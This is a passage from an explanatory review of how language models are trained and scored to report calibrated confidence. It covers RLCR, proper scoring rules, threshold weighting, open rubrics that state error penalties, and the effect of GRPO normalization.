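| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model tended to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which it could not have done by stating its average accuracy every time. The model trained with the plain reward gave almost all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1, while the RLCR model often used values from 0.4 to 0.8.

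The result is much less impressive on new subjects. An ECE of 0.21 means that stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so a user who trusted it would often go wrong.

On CommonsenseQA, one of the six sets, the plain model appeared well calibrated because the questions were easy. Every method got about 90% of them right, and the plain model's stated confidence was always between 85% and 100%. It would have passed a test of high-confidence claims alone on that set, even though its confidence barely changed from question to question.

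In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR matched the plain reward's accuracy (72.7% versus 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate confidence model matched RLCR on ECE and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but it required training and running a second large model. RLCR also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the plain reward. The gain was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where ECE was 0.23, compared with 0.36.

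Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written discussion of doubts. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the plain model to discuss its doubts lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward and uses the confidence a model states in both its reasoning and its answer.

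Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a reward that gave half a point for answering "I don't know". Accuracy was the same, but ECE was 0.31 with the abstention reward. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. That is surely right, but their test put the method at a disadvantage, because they forbade the model to abstain and asked it for percentages it had never been trained to give. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the decision to answer or abstain, the model trained to abstain did better at high penalties.

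### Two other ways to train the number

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score and avoids its danger by separating answering from stating confidence. The model first answers a question, and the answer is fixed. It then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward applies only to that number, so training gives the model no reason to change its answers. The reward treats 0 and 10 as slightly short of certainty, which keeps the penalty finite when the model is certain and mistaken.

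On TriviaQA, this cut the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with accuracy unchanged at 63.1%. The other models ended with larger errors, although ECE fell from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B. Without further training, the Llama model's ECE also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions, but it stayed near 0.29 on CommonsenseQA. Because the coarse scale has no step between 9 and 10, it cannot show someone like the nurse whether an answer is 95% or 99.9% likely to be right.

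Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, set the reward at 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward in another notation. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also trained a version that marks any reasoning step it is unsure of, so that another program can step in before the model settles on an answer.

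The model's stated confidence then determined when it looked something up. Across five sets of questions, the untrained model got 25.9% exactly right with no lookups and 28.4% when it looked up everything. The trained model looked things up on 48.1% of questions and got 41.6% right. Looking up everything had lowered accuracy on two of the sets, including TriviaQA, where it fell from 54.8% to 43.0%. Knowing when not to look something up therefore helped, although part of the gain may come from the training itself rather than from better-timed lookups.

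### Whether the middle range costs correct answers

The main objection to this view is that a model has limited capacity, and it can't use the same capacity both to distinguish 40% confidence from 50% and to get more answers right. The best evidence for this comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several rewards and tested it on five sets of competition problems, including AIME 2024, one of the hardest.

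| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, confidence read from the model's probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 42.5% |
| Correctness reward, confidence stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% |
| Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% |

RLCR's average accuracy was 3.9 points below that of the plain model in the first row. The model in the second row, which stated its confidence but was not rewarded for stating it accurately, was already 3.0 points below the plain model, so the Brier term accounts for less than a point of the drop on average. RLCR did worse on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that set has only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to about two of them.

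Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident, and its more confident responses tend to be better. Making those responses rarer lowers average confidence, as calibration requires, but it also removes right answers. They proved that under these conditions the change that most improves accuracy partly conflicts with the change that most improves calibration.

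The proof is less damaging than it sounds, since it assumes the model's accuracy is fixed and only its confidence changes. If accuracy can change too, and the penalty is the squared gap between accuracy and confidence, the conflict disappears, because an overconfident model can close the gap by getting more answers right.

RLCR's reward suggests a different explanation. A right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence *q*. That difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.4 at 0.2, compared with 1 at every level under the plain reward. The incentive to find the right answer is therefore weakest on problems where the model expects to fail. This is consistent with the results, in which RLCR lost accuracy on both years of AIME and gained a little on the three easier sets, compared with the plain model that stated its confidence. This explanation is still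 a guess, because many training methods rescale rewards within each group of responses, which would undo part of the effect.

Separating the rewards seems to prevent the loss of accuracy, whatever its cause. In Ma and colleagues' method, the model gives its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. The reward for correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for accurate confidence applies only to the stated confidence. For the confidence target, they mix the result of the attempt with the share of correct answers among all attempts at the question, which is a steadier signal than one success or failure. With separate rewards and this mixed target, the model matched the plain model's accuracy and had the lowest ECE in the table. When they recombined the rewards, average accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

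Their method has a flaw that would be easy to fix. It penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that this is not a proper score. Suppose the model gets a question right in 70% of its attempts and cannot tell the right attempts from the wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 after a right attempt and 0.35 after a wrong one. The average difference is smallest when the model claims 0.85, so it learns to overstate its confidence by 15 points. If the method penalised the squared difference instead, the best claim would be 0.7.

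Damani and colleagues had less success training for correctness and calibration separately. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its discussion of doubts and its stated confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but expected calibration error was 0.08, against 0.03 for RLCR. They suspect that an already overconfident model is a poor starting point for calibration training.

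On this evidence, a model can give accurate confidence without losing many right answers, and with separate rewards it may lose none. The complaint about wasted effort is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model states 0.88 for an answer with a 0.95 chance of being right. This adds 0.0049 to its expected Brier penalty, the same as stating 0.43 instead of 0.5. But a user who only accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 wrongly rejects the first answer, while she would reject the second either way. Mohamadi and colleagues' confidence-trained model, which withheld so many correct answers at a threshold of 0.91, may have made many small errors of the first kind. However, a scoring rule can reward honest confidence without penalizing both errors equally. The log score is also proper, and it penalizes the first error about three times as much as the second.

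## The view that every level counts, but confident errors should count more

On a third view, developers should ask for accurate confidence at every level, because somebody may act on a claim of 60%, but penalize mistakes near certainty most, because people rarely check those answers. A score can penalize some mistakes more than others and still reward honesty. The Brier and log scores, for example, both reward a system for stating its true chance of being right, but they penalize false claims differently.

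In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish worked out how much more a score can penalize some errors than others while still rewarding honest reports of confidence. He did this by showing that such scores are sums of the penalties from simple decisions to accept or reject an answer.

### Building a score from decisions

Take a user who accepts an answer only when the system's confidence is above a threshold *t*. Let the system earn 1 − *t* points if she accepts a right answer, lose *t* points if she accepts a wrong one, and earn nothing if she rejects it. These are the stakes set by an error penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), multiplied by 1 − *t*, so the threshold does not move. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, accepting it earns on average

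*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. Tests that state a threshold in the question use essentially this score, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes.

Now suppose the system serves users with every threshold from 0 to 1, and let *w*(*t*) be the weight that the developer gives to users at threshold *t*. The weight can be anything except negative. If the system states a confidence of *q*, the users with thresholds below *q* accept the answer and the others reject it. Adding up their results gives

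score if right = ∫ (1 − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

score if wrong = −∫ *t* *w*(*t*) d*t*

expected score = ∫ (*p* − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*,

where each integral runs from 0 to *q*. As *q* rises from zero, each new threshold adds to the expected score as long as it lies below *p*, and subtracts from it afterwards. The expected score therefore peaks at *q* = *p*, whatever the weights, and the rule is proper. A false report loses |*p* − *t*| × *w*(*t*) at every threshold between the stated confidence and the true chance, and nothing anywhere else.

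With a constant weight of 2, a right answer scores 2*q* − *q*², which is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one scores −*q*². Damani and colleagues used this reward in RLCR. Reporting *q* instead of *p* then lowers the expected score by (*q* − *p*)², the Brier penalty.

Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a right-or-wrong outcome is a weighted sum of this kind, plus terms that do not depend on the report. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved an early version in *Psychometrika* in 1966, and Schervish generalized it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) connects the result to Savage's 1971 work, which gives a quick way to find the weights behind any proper score. The weight at *p* is the second derivative of an honest forecaster's expected score when the true chance is *p*. Under RLCR the expected score is *p*², so the weight is 2 everywhere.

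This limits what supporters of the third view can ask for. At any one threshold, the loss from being on the wrong side depends only on how far *p* is from *t*, so a proper score can't double the penalty just because the error is an overclaim. Losses that do so are not proper, and a later section covers their effects. A developer who wants confident errors penalized more has to give more weight to high thresholds.

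### Whose thresholds count

The log score already counts errors at every confidence level and gives more weight to confident ones. Its weight at threshold *t* is 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 1,000 at 0.999. For a wrong answer given with confidence *q*, integrating the weighted payoff over thresholds from 0 to *q* gives ln(1 − *q*). For a right answer that integral is infinite, so the calculation starts from the score for certainty and subtracts what the system missed at thresholds above *q*, which gives ln *q*. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the equivalence in a betting simulation. Adding up the extra loss at every threshold reproduced the log score's loss to four decimal places, at 0.0891 bits per round for one of the forecasting rules.

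The weights explain why the two scores gave different results for the nurse's system, which stated 99.9% for answers with a 95% chance of being right. That overstatement spans the thresholds from 0.95 to 0.999, where the log score's weight rises from 21 to 1,001 while the Brier score's stays at 2. Stating 0.7 for a chance of 0.5 spans thresholds where the log score's weight is only about twice the Brier score's.

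Each view so far corresponds to a different way of weighting confidence thresholds. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes the possible weightings. A single spike represents one application with one threshold, several spikes represent several applications, and a smooth curve represents a continuous range of applications. A fixed error penalty corresponds to a single spike. Training with the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the third view gives more weight to high ones.

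Even weight isn't neutral between users, because it values a right answer at 1 − *t* points. A user with a threshold of 0.9 gains only 0.1 from a right answer, while a user with a threshold of 0.1 gains 0.9. For a right answer to be worth one point to both, the first user's stakes have to be multiplied by 10 and the second's by about 1.1. In general, if users are spread evenly over the thresholds and all value a right answer equally, the weight is 1/(1 − *t*). This is probably the best argument for the view, because it gives high thresholds more weight by treating users alike, without assuming that confident errors are especially bad. The resulting score is *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

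Other familiar measures also have weights built in. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), David Hand showed that the AUROC of a calibrated classifier also averages over decisions that differ in how bad each type of error is, and that it weights those decisions in an undesirable way. Different proper scores often rank the same forecasters differently, so a developer who simply adopts a standard score favors some users' needs over others' without having considered who those users are.

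It is easy to put the most weight on the wrong confidence levels. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents on their stated chance of finishing a task, weighting each threshold *t* in proportion to *t*^(α−1) × (1 − *t*)^(β−1). The paper recommends a smaller α relative to β to guard against agents that report a high chance of success and then fail, and it tests α = 2 and β = 4. But those weights peak at 0.25 and nearly vanish above 0.9. If the weights are scaled to total one and the true chance is 0.7, the penalty is about 0.002 for stating 0.9 and about 0.019 for stating 0.5. The nurse's system would lose less than a millionth of a point per answer. The weighting makes sense if the decision that matters is whether to abandon a task with a one-in-four chance of success, but it does very little to discourage unjustified certainty.

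### Counting only claims above 90%

The most lopsided version gives weight only to thresholds above a cutoff. For example, the weight could be 10 for thresholds from 0.9 to 1 and zero below. An answer given with confidence *q* of 0.9 or less then scores zero, whether it is right or wrong. Above 0.9, a right answer scores 0.05 − 5(1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −5(*q*² − 0.81), so an answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.0375 if it is right and −0.4625 if it is wrong.

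Suppose an answer has a 0.95 chance of being right. Stating 0.95 scores 0.0125 on average, while stating a confidence below the bar scores zero, so underclaiming loses 0.0125. If the true chance is 0.8, stating 0.95 loses 0.0625 on average, five times as much. Stating a confidence below the bar never lowers the average score by more than 0.05, even if the answer is certain to be right, while claiming certainty for an answer that is certain to be wrong loses 0.95. Although overclaiming can lose far more than underclaiming, stating the true chance always gives the highest average score, sometimes tied with other choices.

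But honest reporting is no longer the only best policy. If the true chance is 0.6, a report of 0.6 gets the same score as 0.1 or 0.9. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a strictly proper rule must put some weight almost everywhere. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves this for any band of thresholds. Its method also shows how to build such a score by raising every confidence below the band to the band's lower end and lowering every confidence above it to the upper end, then applying a strictly proper rule.

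Below the 0.9 bar, right and wrong answers both score zero, so a model gains nothing by lying about its confidence, reporting it honestly, or finding the right answer. The characterization by Tan and colleagues shows that a developer can reward accuracy there by adding a fixed bonus for every right answer, as RLCR does, but the bonus does not encourage honest confidence reports below 0.9.

Adding some weight at every confidence level makes a proper score strict, because the sum of two proper scores is proper, and is strict if either of them is. The table shows the expected totals of three scores for the four systems in the thousand-question example. The last column is the sum of the other two.

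| System | Even weight of 2 | Weight of 10 above 0.9 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 607 | 5 | 612 |
| Uninformative (0.74 throughout) | 548 | 0 | 548 |
| Cautious (0.5 and 0.2) | 481 | 0 | 481 |
| Boastful (1.0 throughout) | 480 | −210 | 270 |

Even weighting rates the cautious and boastful systems almost the same. The bar separates them by 210 points but doesn't distinguish the cautious system from the uninformative one, or from a system that always states zero confidence. The combined score puts the boastful system far behind and still deducts 131 points from the cautious one for not reporting what it knows. This is the most defensible version of the third view. It also answers the opening question about the cautious system, since a target can rule that system out while treating false certainty as worse.

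### What forecasters learned about lopsided scores

People who evaluate forecasts faced this problem long before language models. In 1994, the decision theorist Robert Winkler objected that under scores such as Brier's, an honest forecaster expects her worst score when the chance of the event is 50%. But where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster with no skill can say 10% every day, so the worst expected score should fall at 10% rather than 50%.

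Winkler's remedy starts with a baseline *b*, such as the event's usual frequency. The evaluator subtracts the score *b* would have earned on the same outcome from the forecast's score, then divides by the largest gain possible on the forecast's side of the baseline. Forecasting the baseline scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1 whether or not the event happens. For the Brier score, the threshold weight becomes 2/(1 − *b*)² above the baseline and 2/*b*² below it.

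For the system that gets 74% of its answers right, setting the baseline in Winkler's rule to 0.74 gives thresholds above it a weight of about 30 and those below it 3.7, a ratio of eight. Raising the baseline to 0.9 increases the ratio to 81. Unlike the score that uses only a cutoff, Winkler's rule gives some weight to every threshold, so it stays strictly proper.

In 2011, Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan studied a related problem in forecasts of quantities such as wind speed and inflation. Here a threshold is a value of the quantity, such as a wind speed of 15 metres per second. For each threshold, their score computes a Brier penalty for the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below it. The score then adds the penalties, using weights that the evaluator fixes in advance. An operator worried about storms can give more weight to high wind speeds. The method replaced one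 that multiplied a forecast's log score by a weight that depended on the outcome. Under that earlier method, forecasters could improve their scores by exaggerating the chance of heavily weighted outcomes.

Sebastian Lerch and colleagues warned of this general problem in 2017, calling it the forecaster's dilemma. After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. If only the disasters count, a forecaster who always predicts disaster looks best, and a skilful one who honestly gave a 5% chance looks bad. They advised evaluating all the cases and using the weights of a proper score to emphasise disasters.

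Judging an AI system only by its failures leads to the same mistake. Of the thousand answers in the example, 260 are wrong. On those 260, the accurate system's average confidence is 0.51 and the cautious system's is 0.29. An investigator who looks only at confidence on the errors will prefer the cautious system, although users learn less from its confidence. Incident reviews usually work this way because people don't report correct answers. The reviews are useful for finding faults, but a developer who trains against them teaches the system to lower its confidence.

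### Eight rewards, from lenient to severe

In theory, every strictly proper score leads to the same behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested whether this holds in training by comparing rewards with different threshold weights. They call a reward biased towards overconfidence if it always penalises overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount, and biased towards underconfidence if the reverse holds. Weights that fall as the threshold rises produce a bias towards overconfidence, and weights that rise produce a bias towards underconfidence.

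The bias can be large. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues call the score with weight 1/(1 − *t*) the Brier-log hybrid and credit it to Wu and colleagues. Under that score, stating 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047.

They trained three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, from HotpotQA, and from a version of HotpotQA with two of the ten source texts removed. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on all four sets, Qwen3-4B on two and Gemma on one, giving seven combinations of model and dataset. All the rewards were strictly proper except the plain reward for correctness.

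In the table, overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The averages cover six combinations and leave out Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where three of the rewards led to malformed output in more than half of the responses. The last column is for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at 0.5 | Weight at 0.9 | Average overconfidence | Accuracy on DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
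| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.5 | 42.4% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 42.0% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 42.9% |
| Overconfidence-1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 41.4% |
| Brier (RLCR) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 40.6% |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 41.6% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 39.2% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 26.4% |

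Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards nearer the severe end tend to produce less overconfident models, and the top of the table supports this. On HotpotQA, a model trained with a reward that put almost no weight on high thresholds was nearly as overconfident as one trained for correctness alone (33.1 points against 33.5), even though only honest confidence reports could maximize that reward.

The ordering of the other six rewards is mostly noise. Gemma underclaimed by 6.0 points with the Brier reward and overclaimed by 9.3 with Underconfidence-1, even though Underconfidence-1 should have made it more cautious. With Qwen3-4B on the altered HotpotQA, overconfidence was 14.0 points under Overconfidence-1 and 17.7 under the hybrid. The rewards' names can also be misleading. The hybrid is the most severe of the eight, yet it left models overconfident in five of the six combinations.

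On BigMath, the hybrid's overall error averaged half a point, but the model underclaimed by 10 points on the easiest third of the questions and overclaimed by 17 on the hardest third. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether claims above 90% became more reliable, which is the most important question for this view. Tan and colleagues plotted accuracy at each confidence level for one model on BigMath and judged both the Brier and hybrid versions well calibrated.

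Accuracy fell only slightly in most cases, but on DeepMath the model trained with the hybrid reward got 26.4% right, compared with 42.4% for the model trained with the plain reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that a severe reward first discourages the model's most confident answers, which are more often right, and so leaves it with fewer successes to learn from. This resembles the conflict Ma and colleagues described. If this explanation is right, developers might do better to start with an even weighting and give confident errors more weight once the worst overconfidence has gone, though the experiment did not test this.

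### Why the same ideal leaves different errors

A strictly proper score sets the target for training, but it doesn't determine how quickly the model reaches that target or how the model behaves if it never does.

How quickly training corrects a model depends on the reward's weight at the confidence the model currently states. If the model states *q* and the true chance is *p*, the expected score changes with *q* at the rate (*p* − *q*)*w*(*q*). Suppose a model states 0.95 for answers that are right 60% of the time. The size of this rate is 0.06 under Overconfidence-1000, 0.7 under the Brier reward and 7 under the hybrid. All the models in the experiment began between 43 and 76 points overconfident, so the error that training failed to remove was overconfidence. This explains why the differences were large at the lenient end, and why the severe rewards did not make models underconfident overall.

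The same formula shows a weakness in giving weight only to confidence above 0.9. A model that starts by stating 0.5 gets no signal from small changes in its confidence, because the weight there is zero. It has to state a confidence above 0.9 by chance before it can learn that doing so is rewarded.

Training can also get stuck even with a good scoring rule. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. They discarded and repeated these runs, one of which used the Brier reward. The model was probably using a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, since its written comments expressed great confidence in answers it rated 10.

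Random variation in a model's stated confidence can add another bias. Suppose a model can't hit its intended confidence exactly and lands 0.1 above or below it with equal chance. For an answer with a 0.8 chance of being right, its best aim is still 0.8 under the Brier reward. It is 0.81 under Overconfidence-4 but 0.76 under the hybrid, which penalizes a miss on the high side more. Aiming low under the hybrid is sensible given the model's imprecision, but users will see stated confidence that is too low.

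Finally, a model may not be able to draw every distinction that the ideal requires. Suppose the system in the thousand-question example can use only two confidence values. Under any strictly proper score, the best value for a group of answers is the group's true accuracy, so there is no bias within a group. But the best way to group the answers depends on the score. With even weighting, the loss is smallest when the 0.95 and 0.8 groups are combined at a confidence of 0.886 and the other two at 0.4, which is how the cautious system grouped them. With weight only above 0.9, it is smallest when the 0.95 group is kept separate and everything else is combined at 0.6.

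Neither grouping is better for everyone. With the even grouping, users who lose 0.5, 3 and 9 points for each error would score 610, 380 and 0, because no answer reaches the 0.9 confidence that the strictest user requires. With the top-heavy grouping, they would score 610, 320 and 200. The strictest user gains 200 points and the middle one loses 60, so the top-heavy grouping is better overall unless users like the middle one outnumber users like the strictest one by more than about three to one.

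The combined score from the earlier table, which has a weight of 2 everywhere and an extra 10 above 0.9, still favours the even grouping. The extra weight has to reach about 40 before the 0.95 group gets its own value. Winkler's rule with a baseline of 0.9 is steep enough to separate that group. A developer who wants a limited model to keep its safest answers separate may therefore need a much steeper score than the phrase "confident errors should count more" suggests.

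## The view that the cost of an error should be stated in the question

Under each view so far, a developer decides in advance how heavily to penalize a wrong answer, either by fixing one penalty or by weighting many thresholds. Alternatively, each question can state the penalty for an error, and the system can decide whether its answer is worth the risk.

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed stating the cost of an error in the question in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their article in 2026. They want tests of language models to use open rubrics, which are grading rules that the test-taker can read before answering.

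### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a birthday. A model that doesn't know the date has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses, and no chance if it says it doesn't know. On any question, an answer with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so abstaining is never the better choice.

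The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the effect. The last three columns give the scores per hundred questions those results would earn under different error penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

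If only right answers count, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But that model also guessed too often. It was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

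OpenAI argues that the best-known tests need new grading, because a few extra tests of honesty can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. The arithmetic behind this is indisputable, but it is harder to establish that leaderboards push developers to build models that guess, and OpenAI's own figures show that a company released a model that was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors.

### Stating the penalty

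Under the proposal, each question includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. The instruction also gives the scoring: one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With the error penalty *L* set at this value, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Some university entrance exams in India similarly deduct marks for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

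A test could reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. Adding *L* to the score for every outcome and then dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error, and *L*/(1 + *L*), which is *t*, for an abstention. Every model's total changes in the same way, so the best policy and the ranking of models stay the same. Losing three points for an error is therefore equivalent to earning three quarters of a point for abstaining. Moon words the rule as a reward for abstaining, and the prompt states what fraction of the credit for a right answer an abstention earns.

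The two forms stop being equivalent when a test averages over several penalties. If errors lose points, a mistake at *L* = 9 counts nine times as much as one at *L* = 1, so questions with high penalties dominate the average. If abstentions earn points, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is always one point. The choice of form therefore determines how much each threshold counts, as the weights in a proper score do.

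Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty for an error because no single policy suits every penalty. The table gives the expected totals for the accurate system in the thousand-question example.

| Groups answered | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 740 | 480 | −40 | −1,600 |
| 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 | 720 | 540 | 180 | −900 |
| 0.95 and 0.8 | 620 | 540 | 380 | −100 |
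| 0.95 | 380 | 360 | 320 | 200 |

Answering the first two groups earns 380 points at *L* = 3 but loses 100 at *L* = 9, where answering only the safest group would have earned 200. A system that is told the penalty can get the best total in every column: 740, 540, 380 and 200. A user with perfectly accurate confidence figures would get the same totals, but this approach doesn't require the system to state a number. The zero penalty also helps identify systems that refuse by default, because refusing there can only lower the total.

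Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adjust "behavioural calibration". *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns it into two checks. Among the questions a system answers at threshold *t*, the share it gets right must be above *t*. Among those it declines, the share it would have got right if forced to answer must be below *t*.

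A system can decline too many questions without failing either of these checks. Suppose it declined all thousand questions at a threshold of 0.75. It would pass the second check, because it would have got only 74% of them right had it answered, and the first check would not apply. It would also have given up 380 points. A test of behavioural calibration therefore has to include the total score.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

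In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on four frontier models of late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At penalties of 3 and 9, the baseline scores were lower than the score for always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of the answers given at a penalty of 3 were right, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

They also tried a consistency check, a remedy that relies on whether a model's answers agree with one another. A remedy that only withholds answers can never raise an accuracy score, because it doesn't turn wrong answers into right ones. But if wrong answers carry a penalty of 3, it raises the score whenever fewer than 75% of the withheld answers were right. A developer who looks only at accuracy would discard such a check even if it prevented many errors for each right answer it withheld.

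SimpleQA suits the argument because models get so many of its questions wrong. On a test where a model is right 95% of the time, answering every question still scores an average of half a point per question with a 9-point penalty for each error, and the incentive to abstain is much smaller.

Stating a penalty doesn't ensure that a model responds to it properly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 27B was given a threshold, it put only about two thirds as much weight on its own confidence as on the threshold. Developers may have to train models to respond correctly.

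### A failed attempt to train one model for every threshold

Wu and colleagues tried the obvious method, which they called Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question they drew *t* at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and used the scoring rule above as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024.

The model abstained at much the same rate whatever threshold was in the prompt. At *t* = 0, where it should have answered every question, it declined so many that it often did worse than a model trained only for correctness. At the strictest threshold, it still gave wrong answers. Training reduced errors overall, but the ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose.

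Wu and colleagues thought random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent policy. They stopped stating the threshold and instead trained the model to state its confidence, with a reward averaged over all thresholds. If every threshold has equal weight, that average is the RLCR reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues suggested, more pessimistically, that one model might not serve every penalty because its capacity is too limited. If so, stating the penalty would work only for larger models, or not at all.

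### How normalization erased the penalty

He and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, found a simpler cause in October 2026. Wu and colleagues had used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the same algorithm Wei and colleagues used. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

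Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. For example, if six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong, the rewards are 0 and −1 with a penalty of 1, and 0 and −9 with a penalty of 9. The second set has nine times the standard deviation, so the division makes the two sets identical.

| Eight responses | *L* | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
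|---|---|---|---|
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 6 abstentions, 2 wrong | 9 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 1 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | 9 | 0.42 | −1.72 |

If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher of two rewards, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ), which doesn't depend on *L*. The training signal is therefore the same whatever penalty the question states, so training does little to make the model's answers depend on the penalty.

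Groups with all three outcomes do carry the information. In the table's last two rows, training discourages abstaining when the penalty is 1 and encourages it when the penalty is 9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Groups in which every response had the same outcome became the most common, and the model learns nothing from those. Sampling 16 responses instead of eight roughly doubled the computation needed to generate them and didn't solve the problem.

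### Repairing the reward

He and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC), does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of six abstentions and two errors, an error at *L* = 9 then has nine times the effect of an error at *L* = 1. As a result, questions with high thresholds can outweigh the rest and make training unstable.

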